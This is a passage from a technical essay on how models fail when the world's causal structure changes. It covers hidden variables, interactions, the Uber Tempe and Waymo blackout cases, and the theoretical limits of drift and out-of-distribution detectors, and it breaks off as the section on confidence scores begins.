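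These cases can overlap. One can also describe the icy-road example as a changed mechanism. Friction had been constant during training, and the car had no sensor for it.

### A second medicine with ordinary doses

Suppose that 10% of patients start to take the second medicine, regardless of their dose of the first, and that the response becomes

Y = 0.6X − 0.9M + e

Doses still follow the distribution N(0,1) whether or not a patient takes the second medicine, so a detector that receives only doses can do no better than chance.

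The responses do contain some evidence. At a dose of 1, patients who take the second medicine have an average response of −0.3 instead of 0.6, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 often hides the difference. If the hospital scores each patient by |Y − 0.6X|/0.8 and flags scores above 2, it will flag 19% of patients on the second medicine and 4.6% of the others.

The hospital can also average the model's errors over many patients. The average error falls by 0.09, and the hospital needs about 800 records for that fall to equal three standard errors. If only 1% of patients take the second medicine, it needs about 72,000 records. Even with enough records, the hospital learns only that responses are lower than expected, which a weak batch of the first drug could also explain.

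Recording who takes the second medicine makes the problem much easier, because the hospital can then compare the two groups directly. It needs about 80 records if 10% of patients take the medicine, and about 700 if 1% do. Recording a factor helps more when the factor is rarer.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

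| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
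| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification, it stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path and usually treated her as stationary. When it kept the same classification for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

By the time the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking, because of false alarms. The supervising employee had been looking down and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of several contributing factors.

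The crash is an example of a system recording a factor that it did not use. The sensors had measured a series of positions that led across the road, but the software discarded them. Those positions were available early enough to be useful. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away, and within Uber's limits it could have stopped in about 42 metres if it had started to brake at once. Volvo, which made the car, had also fitted an emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements.

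The software also lacked a possible value for one of its existing variables, an object's goal. It assigned goals such as following a lane to many objects, but it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the pedestrian's observed speed, and only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians might cross away from crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met such pedestrians and been trained to expect them. Pedestrians had crossed this way throughout the tests, so the crossing was not strictly new, but the software did not account for it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, which required no new sensor.

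### Agents that discover new possibilities

Uber's engineers had to repair the software themselves. Some researchers have tried to design agents that can extend their own list of possibilities while they act. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time that lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step.

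Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, add an action called "explore", which may reveal another action that the agent did not know it could take. Let D(t) be the probability that the agent's t-th attempt reveals a new action if all the earlier ones failed. They prove that if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite, an agent using their method can learn to act nearly optimally. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to reveal a new action, no method can guarantee that the agent will learn to do so.

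For example, suppose that D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

The probability of failure never falls below one half, so the agent may well search for ever and find nothing. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability of failure after t attempts is 1/(t + 1), which falls towards zero. After 99 attempts it is 1%, compared with 50.5% in the previous case.

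The agent has to know D(t) in advance, which is a strong assumption about a possibility it has never conceived of. Halpern and colleagues point out that D(t) is constant if the agent searches at random through a finite set of potential actions, such as all the control inputs of a helicopter. In that case, however, somebody has already defined a set that contains the action the agent is looking for.

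They also hold that unawareness of states causes no major problems, because an agent that arrives in a new state can start to learn about it. This is too optimistic about dangerous states. They rate a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst starting state. Suppose one state is a trap that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. Every policy is then rated 0, so an agent that walks straight into the trap counts as nearly optimal.

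A new variable rarely looks like a new state. The dose model does not distinguish a patient on the second medicine from any other patient on the same dose. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) deals with this harder case. It opens with the example of an agent that prescribes a drug until a pharmacologist objects that the drug harms carriers of a newly discovered genetic trait, and that the patient is a carrier.

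Their agent learns partly from an expert who corrects it when it performs badly. Suppose the expert recommends a high dose for one patient and later a low dose for another, and the agent cannot tell the two patients apart. Because the expert is always right, the patients must differ in some variable that the agent does not know about. The agent asks what the difference is, and the expert names a variable. The agent also asks for help when no rule based on the variables it knows could produce the rewards it has received. This second test works only if the rewards have no noise. Two patients with the same record usually respond differently to a dose by chance, so their different responses would not prove that a variable is missing.

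When the agent discovers a variable, it can't recover the variable's past values, an assumption also made in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018). It therefore discards its old counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as a starting point. For instance, suppose it gave a probability of 80% to the response depending on dose alone and 20% to it depending on dose and age. If it reserves 10% for the new variable, as in the experiments, the old explanations get 72% and 18%, and the same explanations with the new variable added get 8% and 2%. The ratio between the old explanations stays at 4 to 1, as in reverse Bayesianism.

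Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to fetch coffee, and at first it knew only one of six variables and one of four actions. The other was a factory task with 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent learned to act optimally in both, and did so faster than a version that started learning from scratch after each discovery. The expert told the agent about something new only when the agent was losing enough reward without it to justify an interruption. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because staying dry added little to its reward.

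When the agent discovers a variable, it keeps its existing estimates of how good each state is, so in effect it treats the variable as making no difference until evidence or advice shows otherwise. This is risky if the variable is, for example, a gene that makes a drug harmful. The method also requires an expert who already knows every relevant variable, so it can't help with factors that nobody has thought of.

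### How much is an unfamiliar state worth?

An agent without an expert has to guess the value of a new state, which is the total reward it can expect from that state onwards. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set this guess to the average value of the states the agent already knows. They present this as a neutral choice when the agent has no information about the new state.

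They then prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that acted optimally from the start. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

if we ignore logarithmic factors. For large T, the regret grows in proportion to √T, so the limit on the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The last term is the price of unawareness, since the method they build on has the same limit without it. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as matching the best methods for agents that know every state, but the last term is no larger than the first only if A is at least H × S. With 10 steps and 100 states, that means at least 1,000 actions.

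The proof depends on strong assumptions. One, which the paper calls the "homeland condition", is that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state. The method guides the agent by upper limits on the value of each state, and the homeland condition ensures that the average is high enough to serve as the upper limit for a new state. The proof does not show that the average is a good estimate of a new state's value.

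An agent that gives a new state the average value of the states it knows may badly overvalue a dangerous one. Suppose the known states are worth 6, 8 and 10, and the agent glimpses a new one worth −100. It will value the new state at 8 and prefer it to the familiar state worth 6. Unfamiliarity can be a sign of danger, because people who collect training data tend to avoid dangerous situations. A cautious designer could have the agent start from the lowest known value instead, but the agent might then never discover a state better than those it knows.

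The proof also assumes that any action in any state has some chance of leading to any other state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, that chance must be at least 0.4% at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the agent will therefore enter each state at least 400 times on average, whatever it does. If one of the states is a fatal crash, the agent will crash about 400 times or more and start a new episode after each crash. This is acceptable in a simulation, where the average is a reasonable starting value because mistakes do little harm. In a hospital or a car on a public road, the guarantee must cover the first visit to such a state.

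### Rare combinations

An interaction can surprise a model even when it has a column for every relevant factor. Suppose each of two conditions, such as a rare disease and an unusual medicine, occurs in 1% of patients. If they are independent, they occur together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of patients, or one in 10,000. With 20 such conditions, there are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18/6 = 1,140 triples:

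| Conditions together | Possible combinations | Frequency of each combination | Patients with at least this many conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 20 | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| Two | 190 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% |
| Three | 1,140 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose each of 20 conditions independently affects 1% of patients. In a hospital's 10,000 records, each pair of conditions will appear once on average, but about 70 of the 190 pairs will not appear at all. Only about 11 of the 1,140 triples will appear. Any particular triple is very rare, but about one patient in 1,000 has at least three of the conditions. The next 10,000 patients will therefore include about ten such people, nearly all with a combination that is new to a model trained on those records.

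A model usually handles patients with two conditions by combining what it learned about each condition separately. This works well if the conditions do not interact, and the model then needs no examples of the combination. But the records rarely show which conditions interact. One patient with a given pair provides little evidence, because individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes 16 such patients, and finding that many takes about 160,000 records.

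### Sixteen times the data

Interactions are hard to estimate even when every combination is common. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose that N people take part in a trial, that half of them receive a treatment, and that half of each group are women. Let σ be the standard deviation of outcomes within each group. The average effect of the treatment is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 people, so its standard error is

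√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect on women minus the effect on men. Calculating it takes four averages, each over N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

Suppose the treatment raises the outcome by 25 points in women and 15 in men, so the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The interaction is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Standard errors are proportional to 1/√N, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people to estimate the interaction with the same relative precision.

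A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. If it does, it will overestimate the interaction by a factor of more than three on average, because only an unusually large estimate can be statistically significant.

The factor is 16 only if the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If the treatment raises the outcome by 30 points in one group and 10 in the other, the interaction equals the average effect and the factor is 4. If the effects are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the average effect and the factor is 1. In the earlier example of dose and age, each unit of the drug raises the response by 0.9 in patients one standard deviation younger than average and by 0.3 in those one standard deviation older. The difference of 0.6 equals the average effect, so the factor is again 4. *Design, analysis and presentation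 of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes consistent with these factors. For a trial with an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, it lists 664 people to detect an interaction twice that size and 10,624, or 16 times as many, to detect one half that size.

All these figures assume groups of equal size, which a trial can arrange but ordinary records seldom provide. If each of two independent conditions occurs in 1% of patients, the standard error of their interaction is about 101σ/√N instead of 4σ/√N, so estimating it equally precisely takes about 640 times as many people. With the dose model's noise, an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.9 requires about 100 people in a balanced trial but 63,000 ordinary records. Builders who suspect an interaction should therefore create the combination deliberately if they can do so safely.

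Searching every pair for interactions can also produce mostly false discoveries. Suppose two of the 190 pairs really interact and the hospital has a 10% chance of detecting each one. At the usual 5% significance level, it can expect about nine false discoveries and 0.2 true ones. Gelman advises against looking for statistically significant interactions in studies that are barely large enough to estimate average effects, and recommends accepting the uncertainty.

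### The San Francisco power cut

The figure of one in 10,000 no longer holds if the conditions have a common cause. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point. Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

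According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. However, a car would sometimes request confirmation that its choice was safe. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed responses, which left some cars adding to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

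A procedure can work in small power cuts and fail in a large one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Waymo's staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request will take 15 minutes to answer. This delay occurs even though no car has met an unfamiliar kind of junction and each is following the same rule as before.

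Waymo had foreseen this case for a single car, but not at this scale across the fleet, where it produced an interaction. A dark signal caused little delay when few other cars needed help, and a busy fleet caused little delay when the signals worked, but the two together caused delays that no one would have expected from either alone. Both conditions were familiar, though, and Waymo could have estimated the backlog in advance from the number of cars, the rate of requests and the number of staff. The backlog was at most an unknown unknown for the software and for whoever planned the confirmations, and it is unclear from the company's account whether anyone had considered the possibility.

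The way the cars affected one another is better evidence of a new interaction. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. The failure of the phone networks may also have contributed, since a car that loses its connection cannot receive an answer, but Waymo does not mention it.

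Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it does less for cars that are already blocking one another, because clearing them requires a plan that covers several cars.

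## Which violations leave a trace in the data

A detector compares current data with data collected under normal conditions. A violation leaves a trace if it changes the distribution of the current data. Without a trace, no detector can do better than chance, so it makes sense to ask what a violation changes before choosing a detector.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts patients' responses from their age, weight and dose. The table gives examples of what each kind of violation might change.

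| What differs | Hidden confounder | Changed mechanism | New variable | New interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single inputs | Patients become sicker, so doses rise | Doctors raise every dose | Doctors lower doses for patients on a second medicine | Doctors cut doses for patients who are both old and underweight |
| Only the dependence among inputs | Wealth starts to affect both weight and dose | Older patients, who used to get lower doses, now get higher ones | A new insurance plan raises doses for the old and lowers them for the young | Dose rises with weight in older patients and falls with it in younger ones |
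| Only the link from inputs to outcomes | Doctors start to favour sicker patients, but the spread of doses stays the same | The drug's effect reverses | A second medicine weakens the drug | The drug stops working in older patients |
| Only the results of interventions | Sicker patients have always received higher doses | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence |
| Nothing yet | All patients so far have been equally ill | The drug's effect changes at doses nobody takes | Nobody takes the second medicine yet | Nobody takes two particular medicines together |

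A detector that checks each input separately can find a shift in a single input. It must examine the inputs together to find a change in how they depend on each other, and it also needs the outcomes to find a change in how the inputs relate to them. In the fourth row, inputs and outcomes look exactly as the model predicts, but the model is wrong about what would happen if someone set the inputs to values that already occur. In the last row, the model is wrong only about conditions that have never occurred.

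Each kind of violation can appear in almost any row, so knowing the kind does not tell us whether a detector could find it. Hidden confounders differ from the other kinds only in the fourth row. A confounder that has been acting since training can stay in that row indefinitely, while the other kinds belong in it only if several changes happen to cancel exactly.

### A ceiling on every detector

The size of a trace limits how well any detector can perform. A standard measure of size is the total variation distance between the normal distribution P and the abnormal distribution Q. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

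d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

The distance d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no case could come from both. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which concerns programs for recognising AI-written essays, explains how this distance limits a detector. An alarm is an event, so at any threshold, a detector with a false-alarm rate of f catches at most a share f + d of the abnormal cases.

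The AUROC equals the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. The limit f + d applies until f reaches 1 − d, and from there on the limit is 1, so

AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−d) (f + d) df + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2

This ceiling is 0.5 when d = 0, 0.595 when d = 0.1 and 0.875 when d = 0.5. To reach an AUROC of 0.9, a detector needs a distance of at least 0.55.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but the formula is an upper bound that the best detector often doesn't reach. When a drug's effect reverses, the distance d between the old and new distributions of a single record is 0.41. The upper bound is then 0.83, while the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.80. A detector reaches the bound only if a share d of the abnormal cases could never be normal, a share d of the normal cases could never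 be abnormal, and the remaining cases are indistinguishable.

If a change affects only outcomes, the inputs have the same distribution before and after it, so d = 0 for the inputs. Every score computed from inputs alone then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This includes the model's confidence, the disagreement among models, and an input's distance from the training data.

Longer windows can make a trace easier to detect. If d is 0.1, some event is ten percentage points more common under one distribution than under the other, and a detector can count how often it occurs in n independent records. The distance between the distributions of whole windows is at least 1 − 2exp(−nd²/2) by a standard inequality, so 600 records raise it from 0.1 to at least 0.9. If d is 0 for single records, it is also 0 for any number of independent records, so a longer window can reveal the change only if the change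 affects how successive records depend on one another.

### Learning from normal data alone

The best possible detector uses full knowledge of both the normal and abnormal distributions, but nobody knows the abnormal distribution of an unknown unknown. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a detector can learn from normal data alone. It defines detection as learnable if a detector trained on more and more normal data approaches the best performance possible for its type, whatever abnormal distribution it faces.

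Detection is provably not learnable if the distributions can be anything. The main obstacle is overlap between the normal and abnormal distributions. If an input can occur under both, its correct classification depends on how common it is among abnormal cases, and normal data contain no information about that. Structural violations usually involve overlap. For example, patients take ordinary doses both before and after the drug's effect reverses.

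Detection may not be learnable even when normal and abnormal cases do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* without restricting the type of detector. Any finite set of normal records leaves gaps, and abnormal cases might lie in them. Detection becomes learnable if there is always some minimum distance between abnormal and normal cases, because the detector can then accept everything within that distance of a recorded case. It is also learnable if the two distributions do not overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly enough.

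Fang and colleagues find other sufficient conditions. For instance, if there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each one has a single detector that is nearly optimal both on the normal data and on every abnormal distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

These conditions are plausible when a classifier trained on animal photographs receives X-rays, but much less plausible when the change is in how ordinary inputs relate to one another or to outcomes. In that case, each record looks normal by itself. A detector can still find the change by scoring windows of records, but its builders have to decide which relations to measure.

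### Drift detection without labels

Engineers who monitor models in use call a change in the data's distribution drift, and they call the recorded outcomes labels. Labels often arrive late or cost money, so many monitoring systems use only inputs. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, start by splitting the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y:

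P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

In virtual drift only P(x) changes, in real drift only P(y | x) changes, and in mixture drift both do. Tan and colleagues note that a detector without labels can find virtual and mixture drift but not real drift. This agrees with the ceiling, since real drift leaves P(x) unchanged and so d = 0 for the inputs.

Their simulations also show how much depends on whether a detector compares inputs separately or jointly. They generated 100 input variables and gave each method a similar computing budget:

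| Change in the inputs | Missed when testing each variable separately | Missed when comparing joint distributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every average rises by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations | 0% | 91–98% |
| Every pair of variables acquires a correlation of 0.05 to 0.08 | 91–99% | 0–5% |

The joint method here estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between batches of records. It and the separate tests both had false-alarm rates of about 5%, and raising alarms at random at that rate would have missed about 95% of the changes. The separate tests were no better than random alarms at finding the new correlations, and the joint method was no better than random alarms at finding the small shifts in averages.

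Tan and colleagues then trained a small neural network to combine the results of four tests. It was right in 71% of trials, compared with 58% for the best single test. However, they trained and tested it on the same kinds of drift, which would not be possible with an unforeseen change.

### How many outcomes are enough?

The hospital can restore a missing trace by recording outcomes, and it may not need many. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a method that needs experts to label at most about 1% of cases. CDSeer groups recent cases by similarity, selects a sample from each group for experts to label, and applies those labels to similar cases. It then trains a second model on the labeled cases and raises an alarm when the second model's predictions differ too often from the deployed model's. On data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, CDSeer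 improved precision (the share of alarms that were correct) by 57% over the leading method of its type and used 99% fewer labels.

If only a small share of cases are labeled, detecting a change can still take a long time. In the earlier example, the hospital needs 50 responses to detect a reversed drug effect. If it records the response of only one patient in 100, it will treat about 5,000 patients before it detects the reversal.

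When outcomes arrive one at a time, the hospital also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. If it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this by treating the evidence as a gambler's wealth. Each prediction has a loss z between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the highest acceptable average loss, ε. The wealth starts at 1, and after each outcome the method multiplies it by

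1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the average loss never exceeds ε, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period.

For example, let z be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 2. A wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a right one by 0.8. With an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If the error rate is 30% from the start, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 20 predictions. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30% after 100 predictions, the wealth will typically have shrunk to about 0.00006 by then, and the alarm will come about 84 predictions after the rise. The size of the bet can depend on earlier results, which can shorten this delay.

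The test makes no assumption about the kind of change, so it suits unknown unknowns. However, it detects only excessive loss, so it can miss a structural violation. If the drug's effect reverses but most patients take doses close to the average, the model's average loss can stay below ε, in which case the test will not raise an alarm.

### Do real changes disturb the inputs too?

Changes that affect only outcomes may be rare. A new disease, for example, alters both who comes to the hospital and how they respond to treatment. Pham and colleagues note that many detectors that work without labels rely on inputs and outcomes changing together, but that nothing guarantees they will.

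The objection is most convincing for systems whose outcomes soon become inputs. A drone's position after one command is part of its input for the next. If its controls reverse, a detector that compares successive inputs will register the drone moving the wrong way, without anyone labeling the outcome. A lender, by contrast, may wait years to learn which borrowers repay.

Even when the inputs do shift, the shift may be too small to help detect the violation. Suppose that the drug's effect reverses while the average dose happens to rise by 0.05 standard deviations. The distance between the old and new dose distributions is 0.02, so no score for a single dose can have an AUROC above 0.52. The hospital needs about 3,600 doses for the rise to equal three standard errors. If it also records patients' responses, it needs only about 50 patients to detect the reversal.

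An alarm based on inputs is also hard to interpret. If the average dose rises by 0.05 and the drug works as before, the detector will raise the same alarm, although the model's predictions are still correct. Inputs shift for many harmless reasons, so staff who investigate every shift may start to ignore the alarms. I agree with the objection that completely invisible changes are probably uncommon outside contrived examples. But a small shift in the inputs can accompany a large change in outcomes, so monitoring inputs is a poor substitute for recording outcomes.

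### Did the drug change, or only the doses?

Once the hospital records outcomes, it can test whether the joint distribution of doses and responses has changed. It labels each record "old" or "new", shuffles the labels many times, and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the observed one. The test controls the false-alarm rate if the records are independent.

If doses have also shifted, a change in the drug's effect is harder to detect. The hospital then needs to check whether patients on the same dose respond as they did before, that is, whether the response is independent of the period, given the dose.

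Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the dose varies continuously, no test can tell whether the rule has changed unless we make further assumptions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every possible unchanged rule, it also detects any given change at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

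This is because continuous doses never match exactly. Every old patient's dose might differ from every new patient's in, say, the tenth decimal place, and a single rule that depended on that digit could produce both sets of responses. No pharmacologist would believe such a rule, but the hospital cannot exclude it from the records alone. The problem disappears if the drug comes in only two strengths, because the hospital can then compare old and new patients at each strength.

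The usual solution is to assume that similar doses have similar effects. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts each of two quantities from a third and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, which is easier to judge than an assumption about the whole joint distribution. Here, the test would predict the response and the period from the dose. It would miss the reversed drug effect, because errors in predicting the response average zero both before and after the reversal. The hospital therefore needs some idea of what kind of change to look for.

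The method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen for finding causes from several environments depends on the same kind of test. Data from more hospitals make such comparisons more informative, but the comparisons still require assumptions about the form of the rule.

### Identical records, different interventions

Some violations leave no trace even in complete records of inputs and outcomes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions into three layers: what we will observe, what will happen if we intervene, and what would have happened if something had been different. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the next. If we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution of models, the chance of an exception would be zero. There are no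 exceptions between the first two layers, because every causal model has a counterpart that produces the same records but responds differently to some intervention.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues has four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the treatment | Recovers without it | Recovers with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

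In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment appears to do nothing. But if the hospital treats everyone, 75% will recover, because the only patients who would benefit are among the untreated. The records can therefore hide a real benefit as well as suggest a false one, as they did in the earlier example of a hidden confounder.

The useless treatment and the effective one produce the same records, so the distance d between the two cases is 0 even when the hospital records every outcome. The ceiling of 0.5 therefore applies to detectors that use outcomes as well as inputs.

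Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, assumptions such as a known causal diagram often allow researchers to predict the result of an intervention from records alone. They prove the theorem for a finite number of variables. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show that observations also do not determine the results of all interventions when the number of variables is infinite. They also prove that no assumption strong enough to derive every "what would have happened" answer from records and experiments can be verified statistically.

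### How much do the records leave open?

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information about interventions the records can lack. One of its constructions is like a lighting system in which a master switch is on half of the time and m other switches copy it. Each of m lamps is on when the master switch and all the switches linked to that lamp are on. An observer sees everything on or everything off, whatever the links are. Each of the m² possible links may be present or absent, so the observer lacks m² bits of information.

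With 10 switches and 10 lamps, 2¹⁰⁰ different systems produce the same observations, so no amount of observation can identify the right one. We can identify it with ten experiments, forcing a different switch off in each. The lamps linked to that switch are then always off, while the others are still on half the time. Repeating each experiment about 14 times, for a total of about 140 trials, leaves less than a 1% chance of getting any link wrong.

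The records leave so much undetermined because only two combinations of values ever occur. Emadi proves that the gap shrinks to a constant, however many variables there are, provided that we know the causal diagram, that every combination of values sometimes occurs, and that the noise terms are independent. If variables share hidden causes, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of variables, even when we know the diagram.

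Someone who wants to trust a particular model can use experiments more selectively. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a list of candidate models that all fit the records. The method looks for an intervention on which the candidates disagree, tries it on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention below a chosen cost would separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the original list, every remaining candidate will correctly predict the result of every intervention within that limit.

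They also prove that more observational data cannot replace the experiments. Suppose two candidate models fit the records but disagree about 40% of interventions. Any model a learner chooses from the records will be wrong about at least 20% of interventions if one of the candidates is true, because it cannot match both where they disagree.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that read coloured digits. In the training images, the ink colour matched the digit's size, so a network could rely on either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the correct, shape-based labels 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network would respond to the other edits.

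The certificate fails without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. In one test, a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate assumed it used, and some of the certificates were wrong. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. Such checks are therefore worth making, but they can miss errors caused by leaving the true model off the list.

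If experiments are too dangerous or expensive, differences between hospitals can sometimes replace them, as in Karlsson and Krijthe's tests for hidden confounders.

### Conditions that have not occurred yet

If nobody takes a second drug yet, the records contain no evidence of how it interacts with the first. Ordinary experiments, such as a randomised trial of the first drug, won't reveal the interaction either. The trial will give the right answer for today's patients, and the model will agree with it.

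Somebody has to create the missing condition to reveal the interaction in advance, for example by giving volunteers both medicines under close supervision. That requires suspecting the right condition or trying many. If one of the 190 pairs among 20 medicines is dangerous, a random test of 19 pairs has a 10% chance of including it. Such a search would never reveal the effect of something that nobody thought to put on the list, such as a food.

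When the condition occurs, it may leave any of the traces in the table. If it changes only outcomes, as the second medicine did in the earlier example, a hospital that records only age, weight and dose will never detect it.

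## Why standard detectors miss violations that do leave a trace

If a violation leaves a trace, some detector could find it. The detectors in common use often don't, because they measure something other than whether a model's assumptions hold. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The designers of each standard detector replace the question of whether the world still matches the model with an easier one.
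2. A structural violation can leave the answer to the easier question unchanged.
3. The detector can therefore miss the violation, even when the data contain plenty of evidence of it.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, defend the first premise for detectors based on image classifiers. The table extends it to the other common types:

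| Detector | What it scores | Easier question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | The highest probability the model gives to any label | Is the model unsure which label to choose? |
| Feature distance | How far a case's internal representation is from those of training cases | Does the network represent this case unusually? |
| Density | How probable the case is under a model of normal data | Are cases like this rare? |
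| Reconstruction | The difference between the case and a copy the model restores | Can the model restore this case? |
| Ensemble | How much several models disagree | Do the training data leave the parameters uncertain? |
| Conformal prediction | The range of outcomes that past errors suggest | What would usually happen if nothing had changed? |

To support the second premise, we need a violation that each detector misses.

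### Confidence

A classifier calculates a number called a logit for each label, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

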